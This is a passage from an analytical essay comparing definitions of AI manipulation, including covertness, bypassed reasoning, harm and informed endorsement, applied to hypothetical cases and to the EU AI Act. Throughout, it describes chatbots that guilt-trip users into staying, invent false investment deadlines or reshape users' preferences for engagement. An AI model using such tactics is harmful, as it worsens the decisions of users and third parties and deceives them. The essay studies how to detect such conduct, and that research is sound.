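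### Instructed and unprompted manipulation

With the intent condition, the hidden-influence account can include case A but not case C, like other definitions that require human intent. Without that condition, the model's instructions make no difference. If the mechanism must be hidden, whether A and C count as manipulation depends on whether the target notices the appeal to guilt, so the definition can exclude a blunt message in A even though the user asked for one that appeals to guilt. It also classifies C and F the same way if their targets are equally likely to see through the same words.

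Other kinds of concealment can distinguish A from C, but not in a useful way. The relative in A may think that a member of her family wrote the messages, while the user in C knows that she is talking to a chatbot. A definition based on hiding the AI's involvement would then count A as manipulation but not C, although both targets give in to guilt.

Disclosure is also a weaker remedy for unprompted manipulation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could reveal their chatbot's goal by quoting its instructions. If the operator in case C published its entire system prompt, users would find nothing in it about making them feel guilty for leaving. To warn them, someone would first have to discover what the chatbot had learned to do from the ratings.

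## Definitions based on bypassed or impaired reasoning

A user who recognizes the chatbot's remark about loneliness as a tactic may still feel guilty and stay. Covertness definitions exclude this case because she notices the influence. Other definitions classify influence by its effect on the target's reasoning. In their simplest form, they refer only to the target, so intentions and the model's instructions are irrelevant.

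Allen Wood describes manipulation as influence that circumvents or subverts someone's rational decision-making, and he accepts that there can be manipulation without a manipulator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thinks that moral arguments go better when words like "manipulation" refer to objective facts and do not already contain a verdict. An assessor who follows Wood can report that a model manipulates people and leave others to decide whether that is wrong.

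Barnhill's definition is more specific about how reasoning goes wrong. The target must fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, usually against her own interest, so excessive guilt can count just as a false belief can. In case C, the user's guilt is probably excessive, assuming the chatbot does not get lonely. Case A is harder to judge because the elderly relative may have some reason to feel guilty, for instance if she once promised the money. Neither judgment depends on who asked for the message.

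### Mistakes without intention

Intention plays a larger role in Noggle's account, which treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator tries to trick someone and, according to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, also sets the standard for which beliefs, desires and emotions are faulty.

As Klenk notes, Noggle revised the account in 2020 to focus on the intention to induce a mistake, mainly to cover manipulation by pressure. Noggle's 2025 version defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state, as before, or an akratic choice, meaning one made against one's own better judgement. For example, a parent may be sure that her teenager should not have a new phone, but buy it after a week of nagging because her resolve gives way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether manipulative pressure always works like this. The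 parent might instead decide, quite sensibly, that buying the phone is worth it for a quiet house, in which case the nagging would have succeeded without inducing a mistake.

Klenk objects that the trickery account and its 2020 revision both miss AI systems that manipulate without intending to. Dropping the intention requirement, so that any influence that works by causing a mistake is manipulation, would cover the chatbot's farewell in case C if the user's guilt is a mistake. But it would also cover a chatbot that misreads a timetable and tells a user the wrong departure time, because this causes a false belief. On Noggle's account, a station clerk who made the same error would not be manipulating the user, because the clerk was not trying to mislead her. Without the intention requirement, the chatbot's error would count as manipulation, and a test for manipulation would partly measure how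 often models get their facts wrong. Pepp and colleagues' explanatory condition would exclude such errors, since the effect on users does not explain why the chatbot gave the wrong time.

Removing intent from the definition also leaves open what counts as a mistake. Noggle's earlier account could define a mistake by the manipulator's own standards, but software may not have any. An assessor therefore has to set the standard herself, for example by deciding how guilty an elderly woman should feel about refusing to give her family money.

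### What counts as bypassing reason

Many writers say that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example would be subliminal advertising as people imagine it, in which a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink without any thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such effects are probably much exaggerated, and that requiring manipulation to bypass reason sets too high a standard in any case. None of the ten common tactics in its opening list bypasses reason so completely. The target of a guilt trip, for example, usually does deliberate, and guilt is one of the things she weighs.

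Under a weaker standard, influence is manipulative if it works without conscious deliberation. But as Klenk notes, people often take the word of a credible source at face value. A traveller who asks a clerk for the right platform walks to it without deliberating, and nobody would say the clerk manipulated her. The same problem arises when people rely on sound rules of thumb. This problem is serious for chatbots because users take many of their answers on trust. A definition that included all these answers would not help an assessor find the manipulative ones, such as guilt trips.

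A definition that instead counted every non-rational influence, including those the target consciously considers, would cover cases that few people would call manipulative. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets would count, as would some appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine how an action would feel to the person it affects. So would dressing up for a job interview, since one good suit is little evidence of what a candidate is like from day to day.

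A defender might reply that emotions can be part of good reasoning. Smoking is dangerous, so fear is a fitting response to it, and the pictures help smokers to reason well. That is plausible, but the defender must then say which emotional appeals are fitting and which are manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this is close to the question the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer.

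Peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without bypassing reason. A teenager whose friends will mock her unless she smokes understands her situation. If she cares a great deal about their opinion, smoking may even be a reasonable choice. Charm can make someone want to please the charmer without affecting her ability to work out how. Klenk cites Marcia Baron, among others, for the objection that the bypassing account misses such cases.

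Moti Gorin concludes that manipulation need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. He defines it as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In his example, a politician manipulates voters without bypassing their reason by giving them good arguments only because good arguments win votes. Massimo Renzo goes further and argues that manipulation makes use of the target's ability to respond to reasons. The manipulator interferes with this ability so that the target does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason.

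Both definitions still require intention, so an assessor would have to remove that requirement. The assessor would also need to know which reasons matter. The teenager, for example, has a social reason to smoke and a medical reason not to. Whether her friends' pressure makes her respond badly to these reasons depends on how much weight each reason deserves.

### True statements that mislead

Influence can also leave someone's reasoning intact but give them misleading information to reason from. Suppose a man wants his friend to miss a flight and sends her a list of twenty fatal plane crashes. Every entry is true, but he leaves out that airlines made 300 million flights in the same period. The risk of a fatal crash was therefore one in 15 million per flight. The friend, who may be thinking consciously and calmly throughout, reads the list carefully, concludes that planes crash often, and stays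 at home.

The list does not circumvent her decision-making, though Wood could say that the list subverts it. Barnhill's definition covers the list more easily, because the friend ends up with a false belief about how dangerous flying is. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers a similar problem with rational persuasion, which it defines as influence that appeals to people's rational faculties, for example by giving them reasons. It says that giving someone false reasons is not obviously rational persuasion. The list is a harder case because every reason on it is true.

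In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) describes a news channel that reports one crime after another by members of a group to suggest that the group commits crimes unusually often. He expects AI systems to become very good at misleading people this way, without lying. Another group of researchers suggested that users could protect themselves by asking a truthful AI system whether they would change their minds after a day's research. Tarsney thinks this is useful but not enough, because people who read an advertisement usually can't question it, and people who talk to a chatbot may not think of the right question.

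### Three causes joined by "or"

Since no single account covers every tactic, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, combine several. They call an AI system's communication manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, and if at least one of the following causes her response:

- The communication has bypassed her rational deliberation.
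- She has adopted a faulty mental state.
- She is under pressure, because the system will impose a cost on her if she does not do what it says.

The system need not intend any of this, and its benefit can be a higher reward or a lower loss. The third cause covers one of the examples, in which a system threatens to stop talking to someone unless she complies.

Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be "too wide-ranging". It can include a sad story, a plot twist, or a joke that works by making the listener briefly believe something false. They suggest that some of these might not count if the system makes clear it is providing entertainment. The definition can also include frightening pictures that help someone stop smoking. They defend this breadth on safety grounds, because they would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it benefits the person.

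The benefit condition is meant to exclude errors, such as a wrong departure time that gains the system nothing. But a system can gain from a person's response even when it caused that response by accident. The chance deadline in case D therefore meets the definition if it leads to a sale that training would have rewarded.

The same condition can exclude case A, as it can under an incentive-based definition, because the relative's payment may bring the model no reward. This exclusion is deliberate, since Kenton and colleagues limit their paper to behaviour that results from designers' mistakes and leave malicious use to other work. An assessor who wants to count instructed manipulation too would have to either drop the condition, which would make the wrong departure time count as manipulation again, or extend it to include benefits to the user.

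### The dispute over breadth

Some definitions join several conditions with "or". In 1978, for example, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Klenk objects that such a definition has the false positives of every condition it includes. If the condition of bypassing reason wrongly covers testimony, any definition that includes it as one option does too.

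Using a separate detector for each of the three causes can produce many false alarms. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, and their errors are independent. Together they flag 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of harmless conversations. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, 100 of them manipulative, that makes about 1,400 false alarms. Even if the detectors find all 100 manipulative conversations, only about one in fifteen flagged conversations is manipulative.

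The safety argument holds despite false alarms if people read the flagged conversations, since checking a false alarm takes a few minutes and a missed case may do a user much more harm. The argument is less convincing if a developer trains a model to avoid everything the detectors flag. The model might stop telling jokes, or stop warning smokers in terms that frighten them. Klenk similarly worries that a very broad definition will overburden designers with requirements.

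He has other objections that would apply even if the detectors made no errors. An either-or definition does not explain what the different forms of manipulation have in common. A remedy for one form may do nothing about another. For example, a disclaimer may help against hidden influence but not against pressure. Influences that are manipulative for different reasons also need different ethical responses, but regulators tend to propose a single response to all of them.

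An assessor can avoid most of the practical problems by reporting each cause separately, such as how often the model creates false beliefs and how often it applies pressure, so that the developer knows what to fix. This doesn't explain what manipulation is, but the assessor may not need to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill argues that for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that makes people complain of manipulation and asking whether it is a problem.

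Another way to limit false positives is to treat no single condition as sufficient. Shlomo Cohen regards manipulation as a cluster concept, which applies more strongly the more of its features an influence has and the greater their degree. These features include exploiting people's psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and having unwanted effects on the target. On this view, a plot twist shares little with clear cases of manipulation, but the farewell in case C may share a good deal. Cohen accepts that there is no sharp boundary, so an assessor who has to pass or fail a model must choose a cutoff.

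### Mechanisms of persuasion

Zachary Kenton later worked on a narrower definition with a group that included Daniel Susser, whose hidden-influence account requires both intention and covertness. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, quote Susser's account but include neither requirement in their own definition. They call a model's output manipulative if it meets all of these conditions:

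- The way the model produces and communicates it is likely to shape, reinforce or change users' behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of users' decision-making.

The last condition excludes some of the false positives. For example, a prompt that relies on a sound rule of thumb may exploit a mental shortcut without making anyone's decision worse. To explain how reasoning can suffer, El-Sayed and colleagues use a distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby between influences that bypass reason by escaping conscious evaluation and influences that counter it by triggering emotions or desires that people are aware of but that conflict with their considered judgement. An obvious guilt trip can counter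 someone's reason without bypassing it, so it is easier to include under a definition that covers both kinds of influence than under one that mentions only bypassing.

They also list the ways in which a model can persuade people, grouped under six mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Examples of what a model might do |
|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Flatter the user, agree with her, claim to depend on her emotionally |
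| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Say "I", use a human name, simulate feelings |
| Personalisation | Remember the user, adapt to her views or personality |
| Deception and lack of transparency | Claim false expertise, misrepresent its identity |
| Manipulative strategies | Apply social pressure, stir up fear, gaslight, threaten |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Set a default, add a decoy option, select evidence that favours one side |

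The selective list of plane crashes belongs in the last row. The remark about loneliness in case C goes in the first, because the paper lists claims of emotional dependence as one way a model can build rapport. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that rapport-seeking always carries some risk of deception, since AI systems have no emotions or bonds with people.

A conversation can involve one of these mechanisms without being manipulative. Personalisation, for example, does little harm in itself. A chatbot can draw on a user's history of burnout to give her better reasons to take a break from work, but it can also draw on her tendency towards anxiety to frighten her more effectively. The assessor still has to judge whether the output is likely to make her decision worse.

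The definition is also slightly too narrow for case A, where the target is a relative rather than the user. It refers to outputs that a model communicates to users, but the relative only receives a message that a user passes on. The paper does include messages that people use word for word to persuade others, so the simplest correction is to replace "users" with "targets".

Some researchers define manipulation much more narrowly. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which evaluates how AI models influence one another, reserves the term for exploiting mental shortcuts and biases to undermine the other side's ability to decide. It puts appeals to a time limit in a separate category, "scarcity", and has other categories for flattery and peer pressure. The false deadline in case B would probably count as scarcity in that evaluation but as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, so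 manipulation rates from the two approaches would not be comparable.

### What people would endorse

Tarsney objects to defining manipulation as bypassing reason because this definition concerns the process of influence, not its result. An AI system that is so trustworthy that people simply believe it, or that uses people's intuitions to lead them to wise choices, could be said to bypass their deliberation. He thinks the important question is whether people would approve of those beliefs and choices on informed reflection.

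His definition depends on what he calls "semi-ideal" conditions. A person is in semi-ideal conditions for a choice if she has seen all the available information relevant to it and has had enough time to think, given how difficult the choice is. Available information is what humanity as a whole can access, for instance on the public internet. The person does not have to understand all the information or reason well.

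A statement is then manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. More precisely, under those conditions she would regard the option it tends to make her choose as worse, for someone in her actual circumstances, than the one she would have chosen without it. Tarsney defines deception in the same way, using beliefs in place of choices.

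In case B, suppose a customer would have left £5,000 in her savings account, but the model tells her the fund closes to new investors tonight, and she buys. An assessor later shows her the fund's public documents, which state that it accepts money every working day and once lost 40% of its value in a year. He gives her a week to think. If she then decides she would have been better off leaving the money in savings, the false deadline was manipulative.

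If she decides instead that the fund suits her, the deadline was not manipulative with respect to that choice. The model told the same lie, though, and it was still deceptive. Suppose she first thought there was a 10% chance that the fund would close tonight, and the model's message raised this to 80%. After reading the documents she would put the chance at 1%, so the message widened the gap between her belief and her informed estimate from 9 percentage points to 79.

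An assessor can also treat the timing of the purchase as the choice. A customer who is happy to own the fund might wish she had waited a week to compare its fees with those of other funds. The false deadline led her not to wait, so it was manipulative with respect to when she bought, even if not whether she bought. That seems the right description of what a false deadline does, but an assessor who considers only the purchase will miss it.

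The limit to public information creates another gap. If only the company's internal records showed that there was no deadline, the customer might still believe in it after seeing everything available to her. Tarsney sets the limit because he wants conditions that researchers could at least roughly create without deciding for themselves what is true or good for the customer.

The word "tends" also complicates the definition when a model talks to many people. Suppose the deadline persuades 30 of every 100 customers who are close to retirement, and 24 of those 30 would regret it on informed reflection. It also persuades 30 of every 100 younger customers, but only 6 of those 30 would regret it. If the assessor goes by what most of the persuaded customers in each group would endorse, the same sentence manipulates customers close to retirement but not younger ones.

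Tarsney's approach handles some of the earlier examples well. The friend who saw the list of plane crashes would not endorse her decision to miss the flight once she had seen the number of safe flights, so the list counts as manipulative. The student in case E presumably would endorse working with more confidence, so the tutor does not manipulate her. The frightening picture also does not manipulate a smoker who would want to stop.

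But Tarsney's approach also permits some methods many people would object to. Suppose a chatbot gets someone to quit smoking by making her feel guilty every evening about how her death would affect her children. If everything it says is accurate and she would endorse quitting, its messages may be neither deceptive nor manipulative in Tarsney's sense. The messages could still involve process harm, as El-Sayed and colleagues define it, if the guilt works against her reasoning.

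Applying the definition to real models would also take a lot of human work. Researchers would have to find out what people believe or choose without the model, what they believe or choose after reading its output, and what they would endorse in conditions close to the semi-ideal ones. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours for a single model, and developers can easily produce many variants of each one. He therefore wants to train other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add context for readers.

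### The same sentence from different sources

Except for Kenton and colleagues' definition, which has a benefit condition, these accounts treat instructed and unprompted manipulation alike. An assessor has to decide whether guilt worsened the relative's decision in case A and the user's decision to stay in case C. The verdicts can still differ, but only because the targets and their decisions differ. On Tarsney's definition, for instance, the message in A may not be manipulative if the relative is rich and would be glad on reflection to have helped, even though the user asked for a guilt trip.

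For the same reason, the accounts do not distinguish case D from case B. If both models write the same false deadline and it affects similar readers in the same way, it damages their reasoning equally. Under Tarsney's definition, it does not matter that the model in D produced the deadline by chance, because "tends" describes how the statement affects people, not how often the model makes it. Likewise, case F counts as manipulation whenever case C does, if the guilt trip affects similar users in the same way.

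That result is sensible for judging whether a message wronged its reader, but predicting what the model will do next requires knowing how often it writes such messages, or why. An assessor could add the explanatory condition, but would then need evidence about the model's training. Without that condition, an outside assessor can apply these definitions using only the conversation and some knowledge of the reader.

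## Definitions based on harm to the target

On the simplest harm-based definition, a system manipulates people when its influence harms them, regardless of how it affects their reasoning. Carroll and colleagues note that the word "manipulation" sounds so negative that harm can seem to be part of its meaning, but that some apparent cases are not clearly harmful.

### Process harm and outcome harm

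Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always involves process harm, because it does not respect the target's ability to deliberate and decide for herself. Other considerations may outweigh this harm, but it always counts against the influence. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and goes against her interests. If the relative in case A recognises the guilt trip and deletes the message, she suffers process harm but no outcome harm.

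Process harm, meaning harm in the way the target is influenced, cannot define manipulation by itself. The assessor would first have to say which ways of influencing a target are wrong. The usual answers are those that hide something or impair the target's reasoning, which the definitions based on covertness and on reasoning already cover. A harm-based definition adds something new only if it refers to outcomes, but it then implies that manipulation can never be harmless or beneficial.

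Organ donation is a common counterexample to defining manipulation by harm. In an opt-in system, people must register to become donors, while in an opt-out system they are donors unless they object. Carroll and colleagues mention such defaults as possible beneficial manipulation, because they work through inertia and the effort of changing a setting. They add that one could still call the default harmful because it overrides people's deliberation. The default would then cause process harm despite its good outcome.

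How good the outcome is depends on what it is compared with. *Approaching the Families of Potential Deceased Organ Donors* reports that in 2017, 19 European countries with opt-out laws had 27.4 deceased donors per million people, compared with 12.1 in 11 countries with opt-in laws. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020) also found higher donation and transplantation rates under opt-out policies, though it describes the policy as one factor among many.

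Some newer studies that follow countries as they switch to opt-out organ donation are less encouraging. Dallacker and colleagues (2024), as summarised by the German news service idw, found no increase in donation after Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales switched. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (2025) compared six countries that switched with 18 that stayed opt-in. It estimated a 7% rise in deceased donors, which was not statistically significant, and a 29% fall in living donors. The researchers attribute the fall to a belief that deceased donors were now meeting the need.

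These figures concern the patients who need organs, but the target of the default is the person it enrols. The default carries out her wish if she was willing to donate but never registered, and goes against it if she objected but never opted out. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* reports that only about 3% of potential donors in England whose registration status was known had opted out, but this doesn't show how many others objected and did nothing. Under a definition that requires harm to the target, the default might count as manipulating the person who objected but not the one who was willing, although it worked on both through inertia.

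### What would have happened otherwise

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turn the most widely accepted philosophical account of harm into a formula. On that account, an action harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Let U be how well off she is after the action, and U* how well off she would have been if the agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. The harm is max(0, U* − U) and the benefit is max(0, U − U*). If the outcome of the default action is uncertain, they average over the possible outcomes.

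The formula does not mention intent. Applying it to a chatbot only requires comparing how people fare with and without the chatbot's influence, so the formula can cover the unprompted farewell in case C as easily as the instructed message in case A.

Separating harm from benefit matters because averages can hide harm. In an example from Richens and colleagues, half of the patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

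| | Survive | Survive, but would have died untreated (benefit) | Die, but would have survived untreated (harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Both treatments raise survival from 50% to 80%, but only the second kills people who would have lived.

A chatbot's effects could have the same structure, and a randomised trial might not show it. Suppose half of the people who ask a chatbot for financial advice lose money, as do half of a control group. The chatbot may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have caused losses for everyone who would otherwise have avoided them and prevented losses for everyone else. The share of people it harmed could be anything from 0% to 50%, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the advice. Richens and colleagues need a causal model of the situation to calculate the exact share.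 Without one, they can only calculate an upper limit.

A definition based on actual outcomes also misses failed attempts. If the relative in case A deletes the message, she is no worse off, so under this definition the model has not manipulated her. Even when an attempt succeeds, whether it counts as manipulation can depend on luck. If the risky fund in case B happens to double in value, the customer is better off for having believed the false deadline, so the deception would not count as manipulation.

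Richens and colleagues also define expected harm, which an assessor can calculate before knowing the outcome. Suppose a guilt-tripping message gets £500 from each of 30 in every 100 relatives, none of whom would otherwise have paid. If we measure harm in money, the expected harm is 0.30 × £500 = £150 per message, including the messages that relatives delete. Expected harm therefore covers most failed attempts, but not a tactic that never works. The assessor also needs to know how often the message works, which is hard to find out before release.

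Harm is also too broad to define manipulation by itself, because a chatbot that gives someone the wrong departure time can harm her without manipulating her. Harm therefore works better as one condition among several, as in Carroll and colleagues' strict definition, which combines incentive, covertness and harm.

### Choosing a baseline

Measuring harm requires a baseline for what would have happened otherwise. The baseline is easy to choose for some systems, such as software that helps experts classify things. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares the answers experts give using such software with the ones they would have given alone. The software can harm a prediction only if the expert would have been right without it.

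For a system that people use every day, there are several plausible baselines. Suppose a user watches six hours of videos a week and says she would like to watch five. Without a recommender, her viewing would drift up to eight hours over the next year. With it, she ends up watching seven. If every extra hour leaves her slightly worse off, the three obvious baselines give these results:

| Baseline | Hours a week | Change with the recommender | Verdict |
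|---|---|---|---|
| Her starting point | 6 | 1 hour more | Harmful |
| Her drift without the recommender | 8 | 1 hour less | Beneficial |
| Her stated wish | 5 | 2 hours more | Harmful |

Of the three baselines, the target's starting point is the easiest to measure, but using it attributes every change for the worse to the system. A viewer might have started watching more because she broke her leg. If the assessor also assumes that any significant change is harmful, as some researchers have, then a news service that changes its readers significantly by informing them would count as harming them.

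Her drift is closest to what Richens and colleagues mean by the default, because it is what would have happened without the recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar baseline for preferences, called "natural preference shifts". Ideally, these would be how a person's preferences would change if she could see all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can observe that, so the paper approximates it with a recommender that picks items at random.

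They tested the idea on simulated users. A recommender that maximised long-run engagement pushed the users' preferences into one narrow region. The researchers then trained a second recommender to also score well when judged by the users' starting preferences and natural preferences. It scored lower than the first on engagement (5.28 versus 7.49) but higher when judged by natural preferences (4.57 versus −1.09). Because the users were simulated and the researchers designed the simulation so that changing preferences would increase engagement, the results show that the method can work but not how much real recommenders change people.

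The phrase "without the recommender" is also unclear. It could mean random videos, the newest videos first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. Suppose that without the first recommender, a rival app would have hooked the user and her viewing would have drifted up to eight hours. The first recommender then looks beneficial because the rival app would have been worse for her.

Richens and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, but Alice still seems to have harmed him. They measure only the direct effect of Alice's action, ignoring that it also stopped Eve. On this approach, the assessor would ignore the rival app.

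But sometimes they include such indirect effects. In another example, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot rescue him, shoots him to spare him the pain. Here they think the total effect matters, which is that Bob dies less painfully. They justify the difference partly by Alice's reason for acting, which was to prevent the torture. An assessor who chose a harm-based definition to avoid questions about intent may therefore still face them when deciding which effects to include. For the recommender, she could ask whether its training had rewarded it for keeping people's viewing down, instead of asking what it intended.

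### Stated wishes

In Richens and colleagues' framework, the user's wish to watch five hours fits more naturally as a measure of how well off she is than as a description of what would have happened without the recommender, since she would then have watched eight. If she is worse off the further she is from five hours, the recommender benefits her, because she is two hours away with it and would be three hours away without it.

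The assessor can conclude that it harms her only by comparing it with something that would have given her five hours, such as a recommender that stops at a limit she sets. Whether that comparison is fair depends on what the company owes her. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about gifts. If Alice does not give Bob golf clubs, she merely fails to benefit him, but if she works in a shop where he has already paid for them, she harms him by not handing them over.

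Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users what they want, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This bases the verdict on what users say they want rather than on what an assessor thinks is good for them. It does not avoid value judgements entirely, because it may be wrong to respect some wishes. A company that sells advertising also has reason not to ask.

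After a year at seven hours, the user might say that seven is what she wants. Judged by her new wish, the recommender has not harmed her, but it may have caused that wish. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned that people end up more satisfied if it soothes their worries about health than if it keeps encouraging them to eat healthily. Alice goes back to fast food and is truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

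In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. He rates the first viewing −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later viewing +100. After three viewings his total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him.

The paper compares eight ways of choosing which of a person's wishes should count, and all of them have flaws. If only the final wishes count, the system can change people into whoever is easiest to please. Counting only the initial wishes may keep people from changing at all. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his wishes, it would push him back towards conspiracy theories whenever he lost interest. Following initial wishes can also lead people into lives they hate. Derek, a character the paper adapts from the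 philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would be miserable if he became one.

The researchers propose one of the eight themselves, based on a condition they call unambiguous desirability. A system meets the condition if, judged by any set of wishes the person could come to have, its influence is at least as good as leaving her alone. Suppose the viewer could only come to want five or seven hours. By either wish, seven hours is better than eight, so the recommender passes. But if she would have come to want eight hours without the recommender, that wish counts too, and the recommender fails because leaving her alone would satisfy it better. In Bob's case, only a system that does nothing passes. The condition is a cautious way to approve a system, but failing it is weak evidence of manipulation, since almost any influence that changes what people want could fail.

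### Politics, values and consent

The viewing example assumes that more viewing is worse, but people disagree much more about beliefs and values. If a chatbot makes someone more sympathetic to higher taxes, some people will think it has harmed her and others will think it has helped her. Carroll and colleagues expect drawing this line in realistic settings to be politically fraught. Using the natural drift as a baseline only hides the problem. Without the system, people might have become more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarised, and someone has to decide whether that drift is a good standard.

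This cannot be settled mathematically either. The paper on changing preferences points out that the same numbers also fit a different story about Bob, in which the influence seems desirable. For instance, he might dread exercise until the system gets him to try it, and then love it.

One option is to count only harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as losing savings or being unable to sleep. Assessors could then report changes in people's political views without calling those changes harmful, which would keep assessors out of most political disputes. But a chatbot that covertly changed people's votes would not count as manipulative unless it harmed them in some other way.

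Carroll and colleagues agree that people can meaningfully consent to influence, and give the example of someone who asks a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics. The student in case E likewise asked the tutoring system to build her confidence, but her consent to that aim may not settle the case, because she may not have considered the methods. If the tutor praised poor work to raise her confidence, she could reasonably say that she had not agreed to that.

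Her consent also doesn't show that the tutor left her better off. Suppose she becomes so confident that she stops revising and fails an exam she would otherwise have passed. The tutor has then harmed her under the counterfactual definition, even though she asked for the influence. Consent is better evidence about process harm, because it shows that the tutor respected her decision. In the ordinary version of case E, where she also learns more than she would have without the tutor, the tutor does her neither kind of harm.

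### Small harms to many people

A system can do a lot of damage without harming any one person very much. If the chatbot in case C keeps each of a million users for three minutes a day longer than they want, each loses about 18 hours a year, and together they lose about 18 million hours. Akbulut and colleagues cite this kind of accumulation as one reason to measure harms below the threshold of "significant harm" in EU law.

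Some general definitions of harm also use a threshold. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm partly in terms of a default level of well-being. As Richens and colleagues describe the definition, an action harms someone only if she ends up below that level. If the level is low, a user who loses three minutes a day will stay above it. Richens and colleagues object to fixed levels because a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms her even though she is still rich. Their own definition has no threshold, so it counts the three lost minutes as harm.

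It also stops benefits to some people from cancelling harms to others. Suppose another million users enjoy the extra three minutes as much as the first million regret them. The average effect is zero, but the harm to the first million is unchanged. The definition doesn't specify how much total harm is too much, so an assessor still has to decide that.

Some damage to society may not show up as harm to any individual. A chatbot might decide a close election by slightly changing millions of people's political opinions, without leaving any of them noticeably worse off.

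### Counting all influence as manipulation

The proposal to treat all intentional influence on users as manipulation avoids disputes about harm. An assessor would not need a baseline or a view about anyone's values, but would still need a test for intent, presumably functional intent.

The drawback is that the proposal would classify systems as manipulative for doing what people use them for, including the tutor in case E and a therapy chatbot that helps someone think less harshly of herself.

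One of the eight options in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues is a strict ban on influence, which requires a system to leave people's preferences exactly as they would have been without it. In most of the paper's examples, only a system that does nothing meets this requirement.

The proposal is more useful as a first filter. A developer could list every way a system has learned to influence people's beliefs or feelings, then examine each for harm, covertness or impaired reasoning. The list would include both the tutor's influence on confidence and the companion chatbot's appeals to guilt, but the developer would not have to call both manipulation.

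### Cases A and C

In case A, the relative suffers the harm, not the user. If she pays £500 that she cannot spare, she is worse off, while the user is £500 better off and may rate the model highly. A study that measured only users' welfare or satisfaction would count the guilt trip as a success. The definition therefore has to refer to the target, and an assessor measuring the harm needs information about someone who never used the model.

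Whether the model harmed the relative also depends on the baseline. If the model had refused, the user might have written a guilt-tripping message himself, and the relative might have paid just as much. Compared with that outcome, the model did her no harm. A developer could use this argument to excuse almost any instructed manipulation, since a determined user can often find another way. Richens and colleagues' treatment of the stolen golf clubs suggests that the assessor can answer this argument by measuring the direct effect of the model's message and ignoring what the user would have written in its place.

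For case C, the natural baseline is a plain goodbye. If the user would have gone to bed but stays another twenty minutes and is tired the next day, the remark about loneliness harmed her. If she is glad she stayed, there may be no outcome harm, though the appeal to guilt may still involve process harm. Neither judgment requires proof that the developer or the chatbot intended the result.

How the model came to write the text doesn't matter under these definitions, as with most definitions based on impaired reasoning. The copied guilt trip in case F and the chance deadline in case D both count as manipulation if they leave the reader worse off, and an assessor who wants to know how much damage a model does should include them.

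## What laws and developers' safety frameworks count as manipulation

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans manipulation only when it meets a combination of conditions about technique, decision-making and harm. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception in general, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

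The EU AI Act does not define the techniques it bans. The fullest interpretation is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025). *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes these guidelines as non-binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

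The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. It added two bans to Article 5. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they cover sexual deepfakes made without consent and child sexual abuse material. They therefore have little to do with influencing people's decisions.

### The elements of Article 5(1)(a)

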